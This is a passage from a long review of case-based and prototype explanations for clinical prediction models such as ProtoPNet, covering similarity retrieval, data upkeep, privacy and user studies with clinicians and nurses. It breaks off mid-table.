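When the patients in the table are ranked with the first weights, the share who deteriorated is 100% for the nearest one, 50% for the nearest two, 33% for the nearest three and 50% for the nearest four. Shares vary this much by chance in small groups. Even if the invented patient's risk is exactly 18% and the matches are perfect, three similar patients will all be stable 55% of the time, and at least two of them will have deteriorated 9% of the time. With 50 patients, the number who deteriorated will usually be between 4 and 14. That range is still imprecise but much less likely to mislead. The disadvantage of using more patients is that the fiftieth will be less like him than the third.

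A display could solve this by giving a count for a large group and details of only a few people in it. For example, it could say, "Of 50 similar patients, 9 deteriorated. The ward average would be 2." This also avoids a problem that Dodge calls self-refuting explanation. In an earlier experiment with a model that predicted reoffending, he and his colleagues found that for 16% of the test cases, most people with identical features did not have the result that the model predicted. An alert at 18% risk is different, because most similar patients should be stable if the estimate is right. But a nurse who sees two stable patients out of three may still conclude that the software has contradicted itself.

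The nearest patient is not always the most informative. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, argue that developers should select cases for how well they explain. One option is an a fortiori case, which makes the point more strongly than the nearest one. If a past patient with a respiratory rate of 22, a blood pressure of 108 and a heart rate of 100 had deteriorated, the nurse would have a better reason to worry about this man than A gives her, because A was sicker to begin with. Gates and Leake, in *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, describe a system that could select a more useful case than the nearest one. The system was for deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with bronchiolitis, a chest infection of young children.

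The explanation could also include a contrasting case. Nugent, Cunningham and Doyle built a system that shows one supporting case, describes how it differs from the new one, and adds a counter-example when the system's confidence falls below a threshold. For an alert, showing a contrasting case every time seems safer, since a model can be confident and wrong. A and B would make a good pair for the invented patient because his readings fall between theirs and are close to both, and their outcomes differ.

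Choosing cases for how well they explain also makes it easy to choose them for how well they persuade. Software that searched only for similar patients who had deteriorated would show patients A and D and leave out B and C. Each case would be real, but the nurse would get a false impression of the risk. The count should therefore be based on all the similar patients, and the display should show how the software chose the cases it describes.

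### Outcomes that treatment changed

The table lists B as stable but doesn't show why. Perhaps B's nurse called the rapid-response team at once and the patient had fluids and antibiotics within the hour. The display would then count B as reassuring, even though the case supports calling the team. A case that records the readings and outcome but not what staff did is missing its middle part, the solution.

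Adding the treatment to each case helps, but it does not show whether the treatment worked. Staff tend to call for help with the patients who look worst, so those patients may do worse than the others even if every call helped. A nurse might infer from the cases that calling is useless or harmful. The display can reduce this risk by stating what staff did for each patient without comparing treated and untreated patients.

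The alerts make the problem worse over time. If nurses respond to them and prevent some deteriorations, the hospital records those patients as stable. Later patients with the same readings will then look safer than they are, particularly if the software uses the new cases for its predictions as well as its explanations.

### Rare patients, old cases and upkeep

Retrieval always returns the nearest patients, however poor the match. A patient with a respiratory rate of 38, a blood pressure of 80 and a heart rate of 150 would still get three "similar" patients from the table, even though the nearest, D, has a similarity of only 0.63. The software needs a minimum similarity and should tell the nurse when no past patient meets it. For someone with an unusual condition, that message may be the most useful information on the screen, because it also suggests that the model was trained on few similar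 cases.

It is hard to set one minimum distance for everyone because, as Dodge points out, the same distance can mean very different things at different values. A difference of two breaths a minute hardly matters between 14 and 16, but may matter a great deal near the point where patients start to deteriorate.

Cases also go out of date. If the ward introduced a new sepsis protocol two years ago, earlier patients' outcomes reflect the old one. Pradeep and colleagues recommend updating or removing such cases, but also want to keep rare ones. These aims conflict when the only comparable patient was on the ward six years ago. Showing the year of each case is better than deleting old cases, because it lets the nurse judge whether they are still relevant.

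Routine upkeep includes correcting errors, removing duplicates and merging similar cases, partly because a smaller collection is faster to search. Pradeep and colleagues suggest comparing the system's accuracy before and after, but accuracy alone is not a sufficient check for risk estimates. Suppose 18 of 100 similar patients deteriorated, and the developers replace the 82 stable ones with 20 typical examples. The system may still distinguish the two groups well, but the nurse would now see 18 deteriorations among 38 patients, or 47% instead of 18%. Developers who reduce a collection therefore have to record how many patients each remaining case represents. Merging cases also means that the nurse would no longer be looking at real people.

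### Other people's records

An explanation built from past patients' cases reveals information about those patients. Dodge notes that removing names may not be enough, because a combination of details such as sex, birth date and location can still identify someone. Staff on a small ward may need even less detail, and many would recognise a 72-year-old who had bowel surgery and died in March.

Age bands and rounded readings reduce the risk that someone could identify a past patient, and a count of outcomes reveals less than individual histories do. But these measures also remove details that the nurse needs to judge whether a match is good. A hospital could show counts to everyone and show individual cases only to staff who are already allowed to see those records.

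A twin needs the data that trained the model, and a hospital that buys the model from a supplier may never receive that data. The hospital could retrieve records of its own similar past patients instead. The nurse would learn more from these about outcomes on her ward, but they could not explain the model's estimate because the model was not trained on them.

### From FLORENCE to the present

Nursing was an early application of the method. Bradburn, Zeleznikow and Adams (1993) described FLORENCE, an expert system that advised on nursing diagnoses for new clients. A nursing diagnosis is a judgement about how a person is coping with illness or treatment, such as being at risk of falling. FLORENCE worked mainly from past cases, with a smaller component that used a model of the subject. Two of its developers also wrote *The application of case-based reasoning to the tasks of health care planning*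 (1994).

Case-based reasoning suited FLORENCE's task better than it suits predicting deterioration. A nursing diagnosis is a solution that a nurse can take from an earlier client, adapt and check against the new client, so all four steps of the method have a purpose. A past patient's deterioration is only an event that may or may not happen again. The cases were also the main basis of FLORENCE's advice, so showing them to a nurse would have been a largely faithful explanation of it.

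Pradeep and colleagues' 2025 survey of 101 articles describes how the field has developed since then. It sorts systems into pure systems, which predict and explain from cases; twin systems; and hybrids, which add methods such as SHAP. Researchers have done substantial work on the first two types and relatively little on hybrids. One recent hybrid combines cases, neural networks and SHAP to diagnose lung cancer. On a ward, a hybrid could use SHAP to find the readings that mattered most for a patient, then compare that patient with past patients on those readings alone.

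Most of the systems in the survey give fixed explanations that do not respond to the user's questions or expertise. The survey recommends interactive explanations and gives the example of software that predicts harmful drug reactions and lets a clinician ask how to reduce a patient's risk. This example only illustrates the design, so it provides no evidence that clinicians would make better decisions. User studies are scarce in general. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and identified 21 distinct twin systems, but fewer than five of the papers they examined had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

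*A practical exploration of the convergence of Case-Based Reasoning* (2024), by the same researchers as the survey, applies case-based reasoning to the choice of explanation itself. It presents iSee, a platform whose cases are earlier experiences of explaining AI systems. Each case records details such as the system's task, the users' knowledge and the purpose of the explanation, and the platform retrieves the explanation methods that suited similar situations. A hospital could get useful ideas from iSee, but its recommendations depend on how earlier users judged their explanations. If those users only reported whether they liked the explanations, iSee would recommend the ones people like.

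## Networks that compare a new image with learned examples

The similarity formula for ward patients compares named readings, but an image has none. Two chest X-rays of the same pneumonia can differ in almost every pixel because the patient stood slightly differently. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a network that learns which parts of images to compare and classifies a new image from those comparisons. They presented this prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, at a conference in 2019. Cynthia Rudin, who opposes post-hoc explanation, co-wrote the paper. Researchers have since adapted the network for mammograms, brain recordings and ultrasound.

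### From patches to a prediction

Chen and colleagues used photographs of 200 bird species as their main example. The first part of ProtoPNet, an ordinary image network, turns a photograph into a seven-by-seven grid of patches and describes each patch with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, called its features. Nobody decides in advance what these numbers stand for. A prototype is a list of the same length, and the network learns ten prototypes for each species.

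For a new photograph, the network calculates the squared distance d between a prototype and each of the 49 patches. It keeps the smallest distance and converts it into a score:

similarity = log [ (d + 1) / (d + ε) ]

The tiny constant ε keeps the score finite when the patch and the prototype are identical. In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the bird's head scored 3.95 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. The network multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results for each species, and chooses the species with the highest total.

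Suppose the invented patient has a chest X-ray to find out why he is breathing fast, and a network classifies the image as pneumonia or clear lungs using two prototypes for each class. To keep the arithmetic simple, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

| Prototype | Distance to his closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Pneumonia, second | 0.50 | 1.10 |
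| Clear lungs, first | 0.30 | 1.47 |
| Clear lungs, second | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The totals are 4.14 for pneumonia and 2.16 for clear lungs. The network converts these into a probability by raising e to the power of each total and taking pneumonia's share of the sum, which is 88%. The display could show each prototype, the part of his X-ray that matched it, and the score, and a clinician could redo the addition.

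Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts its features and prototypes together, so that every training image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class and far from those of other classes. At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers that can't be viewed as an image, so the second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest patch from a training image of the same class. Projection changes the model slightly, but Chen and colleagues prove that correct, fairly confident predictions stay the same if the prototypes move only a short distance. The third stage adjusts the weights.

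On the bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same image networks without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six networks.

### How far the explanation is the computation

ProtoPNet's prediction is the weighted sum of its similarity scores, so showing all the prototypes, scores and weights accounts for everything the network does after it calculates the features. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives this as a reason for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable, and adds that the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the weighted sum, but whether the prototypes are meaningful has to be checked for each model.

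The network can give a high similarity score to two patches that neither look alike to a clinician nor show the same disease, because the score measures only how close the patches' features, which are lists of numbers, are to each other. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this problem with bird photographs in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They altered some pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. A prototype of a bird's head then matched another bird's belly with a very high score, although the network still named the species correctly.

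Such noise has to be designed, so it is unlikely to arise by accident in a hospital. In their other, more realistic experiment, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, as happens when images come from different sources. The trained networks found strong matches in compressed test photographs, but the scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, and the explanations did not show this. A hospital could have the same problem if most of its pneumonia X-rays came from one portable machine. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that the speckle in ultrasound images could also mislead these networks, though they did not test it.

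In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked online participants to rate how similar ProtoPNet's matched patches were, and found no significant relationship between those ratings and the network's similarity scores. The participants were not bird experts. Clinicians looking at familiar anatomy might agree with a network more often, or might notice more of its mistakes.

The box that the software draws around the best-matching region is also less exact than it looks, because in a deep network the features of one patch usually depend on pixels well outside it. The box does not show whether the match rests on brightness, shape or texture, either. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) offers a method for explaining what a prototype represents. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) instead illustrates each prototype with several training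 patches, so that the viewer can work out what they have in common. In its user study, people were right 62.1% of the time with these explanations and 51.5% of the time, no better than guessing, with ProtoPNet's single patches.

### The mammography version

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to classify the edges of breast lumps, which help radiologists judge whether a lump is cancerous. It was accurate in validation, but on average only 51% of the pixels that most strongly matched its learned examples were within the lump. The rest were in surrounding tissue that should have been irrelevant.

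A radiologist then marked the important part of the edge on 30 images, and the researchers penalised the network during training for matching anywhere else. With this and some other changes, the share within the lump rose to 94%, but the share on the part of the edge the radiologist considered important rose only from 24% to 41%. The new network classified edges about as well as a comparable black box, with an AUC of 0.951 against 0.947, although the test set had just 78 images. Barnett and colleagues left testing it with radiologists to future work. Their first attempt shows why a hospital should ask where a prototype network's matches fall, as well as how accurate it is.

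### Estimating the age of a fetus

In their gestational-age study, Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford tested what clinicians do with such explanations. The participants were nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, a doctor training in obstetrics. Seven of the ten scanned pregnant women every day, and four had at least ten years' experience. In each of the three stages, they judged 65 ultrasound images of the fetal head, spread roughly evenly between 13 and 42 weeks of gestation.

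The researchers had to change ProtoPNet because it sorts images into classes, whereas age is continuous. They divided the age range into 13 bands, most of them about two weeks wide. Fetuses in neighbouring bands look alike, so they also dropped the rule that each prototype belongs to a single class. The resulting network had 65 prototypes, too many to show a clinician, so they removed every weight below 0.25 and trained it further. Four prototypes then accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, compared with 42% before this pruning. The four prototypes shown on the screen were used in the calculation, but about a fifth of it was not shown.

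| Average across participants | Image alone | With the estimate | With the explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Estimates within the model's age band | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
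| Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The model's estimate reduced participants' error by almost eight days, a statistically significant change, and adding the explanation reduced it by a further 1.4 days, which was not significant. Of the measures in the table, only confidence changed significantly when the explanation was added, and by just 0.06 of a point. Trust, if anything, fell slightly. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average, so even with explanations the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

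A non-significant result from ten people does not show that explanations have no effect. The article lists how much each person's error changed between the last two stages. The 95% confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from those ten figures, runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days. An improvement of four days would matter to an obstetrician, and this study could easily have missed it.

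### Who improved and who did worse

With explanations, six participants became more accurate and four became less accurate. The table shows five participants for whom the article reports both the change in error and how often they agreed with the model.

| Participant | Agreement before and after the explanation | Change in error | Comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% to 98% | 7.1 days lower | Showed which area the model used, which raised trust |
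| 1 | 29% to 37% | 7.1 days lower | Suggested where to look, but was sometimes completely off |
| 4 | 100% to 100% | 1.1 days lower | Helped with estimating |
| 6 | 100% to 100% | 0.4 days higher | Not very useful; proof of accuracy would be enough |
| 8 | 97% to 69% | 4.4 days higher | Lost interest in the model and did not reveal its predictions |

Participant 0 probably improved by deferring to a model that was likely to be more accurate than any unaided estimate, so the improvement isn't evidence that the explanation helped anyone judge the advice. Participant 8 lost accuracy by relying less on the same model. Participant 1's result is more encouraging because their error fell without much increase in their agreement with the model. The explanation may have directed their attention to a useful part of the image, though practice could have had the same effect by the third stage.

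Participants who rated the explanations as helpful tended to be the ones who improved. Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that people knew whether the explanations were helping them, in contrast to what Nagendran's group had found. Age, experience and prior opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit, but with ten participants, the study could have detected only a very strong predictor. Participants who found the explanations helpful also gave more high and low confidence ratings in the last stage, while the others mostly chose the middle of the scale. The researchers suggest that the first group used the explanations to judge when to be confident, but they did not report whether those confident estimates were more accurate.

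Nicolson and colleagues conclude that explanations can make some clinicians perform worse, and they criticise the EU's AI Act for assuming that explanations improve human oversight. The criticism is reasonable, but the results support it only weakly. People's accuracy varies between sessions, so some of the ten participants would have done worse in the third stage even if the explanations had no effect.

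### Why trust did not rise

Several participants could not see the resemblance that the explanation was supposed to show. One wrote that the heat maps and boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image". The box sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the forehead, although the head in the new image was in a different position. This participant also noticed boxes in an area too full of ultrasound artefacts for a person to analyse by eye, and wondered whether the algorithm could. The comment fits Hoffmann's warning about speckle, but nobody checked whether the network was using real anatomy or noise in that area.

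Another participant did not understand why some explanations referred to completely different ages from the one in the image. This may be because the redesign let a prototype count towards several age bands, so an image of a much younger fetus could legitimately contribute to the estimate for an older one. Such an explanation may accurately reflect the calculation, but it makes little sense to someone who has been told that "this looks like that".

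Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some participants lost trust because the explanations did not match how they estimate age themselves. Sonographers work with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and none of the ten had used heat maps to analyse images before. Interpreting an unfamiliar display also takes mental effort that could have gone into the estimate. The researchers did not measure this effort, and participants were not significantly slower with explanations (19.6 seconds per image, compared with 17.2 without). The researchers recommend explanations that follow diagnostic guidelines rather than a different explanation for each user, along with clearer displays and training.

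This account is plausible, but it is risky to aim for explanations that agree more closely with clinicians' reasoning. A display that always boxed the landmarks sonographers use would probably earn more trust even if the model didn't use them. The mammography researchers took a safer route by changing what the network matched, which improved the explanations by making the model itself more sensible.

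Participant 6 did not need an explanation once the model was known to be accurate. Other clinicians want both accuracy and explanations. Six radiologists questioned for *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) named thorough performance testing and justification of predictions as their criteria for trusting AI, and four of them stressed explanations. After the Oxford study, participants were less comfortable with using such algorithms to estimate gestational age in their own practice, and their average agreement fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5. The article does not show whether the explanations or just the experience of using the model caused this drop.

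### What carries over to nurses

Sonographers normally estimate gestational age by measuring the head and consulting a growth chart. Judging it by eye was new to all ten, so they may have deferred to the model more readily than they would on familiar work. The study recruited nobody as a nurse. A ward nurse assesses breathless patients every day and has the patient in front of her, whereas the sonographers had a single still image. The study also recorded only first reactions, and people may learn to read such explanations over months of use.

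In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) built a prototype network that sorts brain recordings from intensive care into six categories, such as seizures. Eight people, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several physicians, classified 100 recordings with and without the software, two weeks apart. Average accuracy was 47% without the software and 71% with it, and all eight did better with it. The researchers randomised the order, so practice is a less likely explanation than in the Oxford study.

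The software showed a similar earlier recording alongside the model's probability for each category, and no one saw the probabilities alone. The whole improvement could therefore have come from the predictions, as most of it did in Oxford. The researchers had also chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed. These are probably easier for a model than the ambiguous recordings that staff most need help with.

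## Comparing case-based explanations with other kinds

The sonographers and the EEG readers saw only one kind of explanation, so their results cannot show whether another kind would have helped them more. To compare explanations, researchers have to give clinicians similar predictions with different explanations. They can then ask clinicians which explanation they prefer or check what clinicians decide with each one, and these two measures often favor different explanations.

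### What clinicians say they prefer

*Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Hou and Wang, 2025) surveyed 32 American clinicians recruited through a freelancing website, 25 of them nurses or nurse practitioners. A model had predicted from intensive care admission notes whether patients would die in hospital. Each clinician saw predictions for four patients, each with a different kind of explanation. Two kinds highlighted words in the note, one using LIME and the other using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that control how much it draws on each word. The third showed the three most similar past patients who had the outcome the model predicted. The fourth gave reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4.

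Fifteen participants liked the written reasons best and 12 preferred LIME. Nobody put the attention highlights first, and several complained that the highlights included words such as "of" and "with". Participants liked the similar patients least for use in real clinical work, with a reported average rank of 4 out of 4. That average is probably rounded, because an exact 4 would mean everyone put them last, and the other three methods received only 27 first choices in total.

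However, many more participants said their trust increased with similar patients or written reasons than with either kind of highlighting. Hou and Wang conclude that clinicians value evidence from real cases, and suggest combining it with written reasons. The low ranking may be partly due to a weak search for similar patients. Fourteen participants criticised the quality of the similar-patient explanations, and some wanted closer matches. The search was hard to train because the researchers had no records that clinicians had already labelled as similar.

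The favourite explanation also had the weakest connection to the predictive model. GPT-4 wrote it from the note and the predicted outcome, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones behind the prediction. One participant compared such text to a nurse's note for a doctor, and the invented patient's nurse might use it that way when she calls for help. She could fairly pass on the findings it mentions, but not as the model's reasons. The survey did not ask participants to make clinical decisions, and the researchers had checked the explanations beforehand to keep out obvious errors.

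Cases can also confuse people. In *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols*, ten participants talked through their reactions to software that predicted whether lung cancer would return. The software explained its score by showing the past patients who had most influenced that score. Seven participants said these patients confused or misled them, and two recalled that the score had been clear on its own. Participants who expected to see similar patients rather than influential ones may well have been puzzled.

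### An experiment with right and wrong predictions

Researchers in Ireland compared case-based explanations with feature attributions in an online survey published in 2022. They analysed answers from 19 obstetricians, four dietitians and two midwives. The software used five facts, such as age, weight and family history, to predict whether a pregnant woman would develop gestational diabetes, diabetes that begins in pregnancy. For each of four women, participants estimated the risk, saw the software's prediction with an explanation, and estimated the risk again. Two predictions came with a SHAP chart and two with the most similar past patient. One prediction in each pair was wrong.

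The software predicted only "high risk" or "low risk", which the researchers treated as advice of 100% or 0%. Someone who moved from 40% to 70% after a high-risk prediction would therefore have a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation or between right and wrong predictions. When the explanation showed similar patients, it was, if anything, higher for wrong predictions.

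Ten participants wanted only the SHAP chart, one wanted only the similar patient, 12 wanted both and two wanted neither. But those who preferred the chart did not follow the advice significantly more when the chart was shown.

The researchers warn that both kinds of explanation may lead to over-reliance. Their participants followed wrong advice, but every prediction they saw came with an explanation, so the explanations may not have been the cause. With 25 people and four cases, the survey may also have been too small to detect a moderate difference between the two kinds.

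A bigger problem is that the software looked for a similar patient only among past patients whose outcome matched its prediction. When it wrongly predicted diabetes, it showed a woman who had developed diabetes, even if the closest match overall had not. Participants could not notice the mistake from such a case. One obstetrician objected that a single similar patient does not predict anyone's risk and asked for a large group instead. The experiment is therefore a poor test of a display that counts the outcomes of 50 similar patients.

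### When examples helped

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, found more favourable results for case-based explanations. Their participants were 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Everyone first judged four patients using the Centor score, an established rule that adds points for symptoms and age. They then judged four others using a mock-up that looked like an AI system. The researchers randomly assigned them to see its predictions with accuracy figures, a chart of feature contributions, or examples, which were photographs of four other throats, two with the predicted result and two with the opposite one.

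| Average result | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature contributions | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with strep throat identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Patients without it identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Patients without it sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |
| Trust, out of 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Understanding, out of 7 | 5.20 | 4.68 | 4.97 | 4.82 |

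The comparison with the Centor score is not a fair test of AI. The mock-up displayed "positive" or "negative", whereas the Centor display showed a likelihood of only 11–17% for patients who had strep throat. Most participants answered that these patients did not have it. Nurses on a ward who are shown 18% without the 4% average beside it could react similarly.

Among the three AI groups, participants shown examples were significantly better at recognizing patients without strep throat than those shown feature contributions. The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, understanding or the number of tests.

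Participants may have improved because they compared the photographs and judged the throat better, or because the examples made them readier to accept the advice. The mock-up was right every time, so both would have produced the same result. If it had been wrong, accepting its advice more readily would have made their decisions worse. Each participant judged only two patients without strep throat in the AI part. The researchers chose the similar photographs by hand, and a real search might not choose them as well. The nurse practitioners reported more trust than the physicians, but there were only about four of them for each kind of explanation.

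### When pointing helped more

A 2024 American experiment had almost the opposite result. It randomly assigned 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to one of two explanations for simulated advice about chest X-rays. One group saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Each physician read eight X-rays, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice.

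When the advice was correct, physicians made the right diagnosis 93% of the time with boxes and 85% with examples. The largest gap was for a rib fracture, which 64% diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with an example. This makes sense because a fracture is easier to see once its location is marked. Physicians also spent about four seconds less considering the advice when it came with a box.

When the advice was incorrect, physicians were right 24% of the time with boxes and 26% with examples, a difference well within chance. The researchers assigned correct and incorrect advice to the X-rays at random, so harder images probably don't explain the drop in accuracy. Physicians accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether it was right or wrong. Yet their confidence and ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so they seem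 not to have noticed that the kind of explanation affected their decisions.

The two experiments' results differ partly because their "feature-based" explanations were different. The box on the X-ray showed physicians where to look, while the chart for strep throat listed signs such as redness and pus, which participants could already see in the photograph. A feature attribution on the ward is more like the chart, since the nurse already knows the invented patient's respiratory rate. But the past cases matched to him would be rows of numbers, which she could not compare at a glance as she could two photographs of throats. The Irish survey, which also used figures from a record, is the closest of the three studies to her situation, and it found no difference.

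In a 2020 experiment on skin cancer, Tschandl and colleagues compared several kinds of software output, including similar images with known diagnoses. According to Gomez and colleagues, seeing a probability for each possible diagnosis made clinicians more accurate than they were unaided, but seeing only a probability of cancer or the similar images did not. Clinicians must work out for themselves what the images imply, so similar patients seem a poor substitute for an estimate, though they may still be useful beside one.

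In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, a study outside medicine, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) found that people made better decisions with examples than with feature-based explanations, which increased over-reliance on the AI. But in earlier research on clinicians, summarized in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changed how much weight they gave to advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

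### Five conditions for checking prescriptions

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, compared more kinds of explanation in a single study. Their 41 participants were medical practitioners who often used decision support. According to Lu, in *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions in a mock-up of familiar software, which gave both correct and incorrect recommendations. Each recommendation came with no explanation or with one of four kinds: local (the reasons for that recommendation), example-based, counterfactual or global (how the model works in general). Every participant tried the different kinds, and interviews followed.

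Practitioners differed in how far they thought an explanation helped them calibrate their trust, depending on the kind of explanation and on whether the display suited the constraints and scope of their job. Lu classifies the measure of trust as self-reported and notes a risk that explanations lead to over-reliance. The study is therefore stronger evidence about how practitioners experience explanations than about which kind prevents mistakes. Its finding about job constraints is probably the more useful one for a hospital, because a display that suits a pharmacist checking prescriptions at a desk may not suit a nurse with six patients.

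The same group had earlier interviewed 16 physicians and pharmacists about five kinds of explanation for cancer prescriptions. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the group classed a person's trust as high or low only if it was consistent across all five. This makes sense for describing people, but it leaves out the differences between kinds of explanation, which a designer needs to know.

### Showing how the software found the cases

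Designers who show nurses similar patients must also decide whether to show how the software found them. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson tested one version of this choice at Indiana University in 2023, in *Cases are King*. Their software used details such as a person's build, drinks and time in the pub to predict whether they were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. One group of participants entered all the details at once. Two other groups answered questions one at a time as the software narrowed its search, each group in a different order. The analysis covered 89 people, none recruited as clinicians and 90% with a background in science or technology.

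Following the search made no significant difference to how good or convincing people found the explanations, or to how much they would trust the system in future. But answering questions in sequence shows only a little of how retrieval works. Participants never saw weights like those that determined whether patient C or D appeared for the invented patient, so the experiment does not show whether nurses would find such weights useful.

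Each participant also saw the cases presented in four ways: the nearest case alone, the nearest case with a table of similarities, the same information in sentences, and the nearest case beside the nearest one with the opposite outcome. Neither the table nor the sentences scored significantly higher than the nearest case alone. The contrasting case lowered ratings, with trust about 0.3 points lower than with the table on a five-point scale.

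About half of the predictions in Gates and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so lower trust may have been the right response, although they treat the lower ratings as a disadvantage. They did not ask participants whether they thought each prediction was correct, so it is unclear whether the contrasting cases helped them spot errors. An earlier study by Doyle's group, which included advice on admitting children with bronchiolitis, found that contrasting cases had little effect overall but were useful when people thought the recommendation was wrong. For a ward, this finding is a reason to keep the contrasting case even if it leads nurses to rate the display lower.

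### Letting clinicians steer the search

Cai, Reif and colleagues built a system at Google that finds past tissue images similar to a new one (*Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making*, 2019). Pathologists could change the search by selecting a region to match, marking results they wanted more of, or moving a slider for a feature such as fused glands, which helps distinguish grades of prostate cancer.

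The slider works on the list of 128 numbers, q, that a neural network produces for each image. Pathologists label some images that show fused glands, and a simple classifier finds the direction, v, that separates them from images that don't. The software then searches near

new search point = q + s × v,

where s is the slider's setting. At 0.5, the search moves half of v towards images with fused glands. About 20 labelled images were enough to find nearly the same direction as the full set. In a blind comparison covering four features, pathologists rated the presence of the chosen feature at 5.4 out of 7 after this adjustment and 2.6 before it.

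Twelve pathologists then used the steerable system for three difficult prostate images and an ordinary ranked list of similar images for three others. They rated the system's capability, one of two measures of trust, at 6.0 out of 7 and the list's at 4.7. They also found the system's images more useful, 4.7 against 3.7, and all 12 preferred it. Their diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. With only 72 readings, the experiment could have missed a difference in accuracy, but it gives no evidence that the extra trust came with better diagnoses.

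Pathologists used the tools both to search and to test the software. Some moved the fused-glands slider to see where a borderline image stood between two grades. One wanted a "safety net" of other things the image could be. A nurse might similarly ask for patients with the same breathing but a normal pulse. However, she could keep adjusting the search until the patients on the screen supported what she already believed. Cai and colleagues did not test for this. A ward version should keep the original count of outcomes visible however she changes the search.

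### When to choose cases

The best kind of explanation depends on what the nurse wants to know. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends attributions for users who want to understand a prediction or confirm a decision, and cases for users who want evidence from real patients. This distinction is useful, but a nurse who wants to confirm a decision needs evidence that could show she is wrong. If she suspects that a loose sensor caused an alert, a short list of the readings that contributed to it will help her more than similar cases would. She needs cases to find out how often patients like hers deteriorate, because attributions don't include patient outcomes.

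Cases are worth adding only if the hospital can find enough close matches and selects them without regard to the prediction. In both the Irish survey and Hou and Wang's, participants saw only patients whose outcomes agreed with the software's prediction. Showing a count of all the close matches, along with a contrasting pair such as patients A and B, avoids this bias. The software's estimate should stay on the screen beside the count and the pair.

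A designer has little reason to choose case-based explanations to increase trust or to help clinicians catch the software's mistakes. In the Irish and American experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice about as readily when it came with examples as when it came with feature-based explanations. If the matches are poor or the records leave out what staff did for each patient, it is better to omit the cases and show the man's own readings since his operation.

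## Testing explanations with nurses

Most participants in those comparisons were physicians, and a nurse deciding whether to call for help may use an explanation differently. A few experiments have recruited nurses or nursing students. The largest is the most useful here because it compared predictions with and without an explanation and included predictions that were badly wrong.

### Ten intensive care patients

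Morey, Rayo and Woods published this experiment in npj Digital Medicine and describe it for general readers in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive care cases under four conditions. In the first, participants had no AI help. In the second, they saw the model's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. In the third, they saw the patient's vital signs with AI annotations highlighting relevant data. In the fourth, they saw both the percentage and the annotations.

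Such annotations are a simple feature-based explanation. Like a feature attribution, they point to particular readings, but they don't show how much each reading contributed to the estimate. For the invented patient, the annotated chart might highlight his respiratory rate of 24 and heart rate of 108, and the combined version would also show the 18% estimate.

Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. A good judge would give high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others. The researchers measured how well participants separated the two groups without AI, and expressed the AI's effect as a percentage of that baseline.

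The table shows how such percentages could arise, using invented ratings and taking the difference between the two groups' averages as the measure.

| | Average concern, emergencies | Average concern, other patients | Difference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | – |
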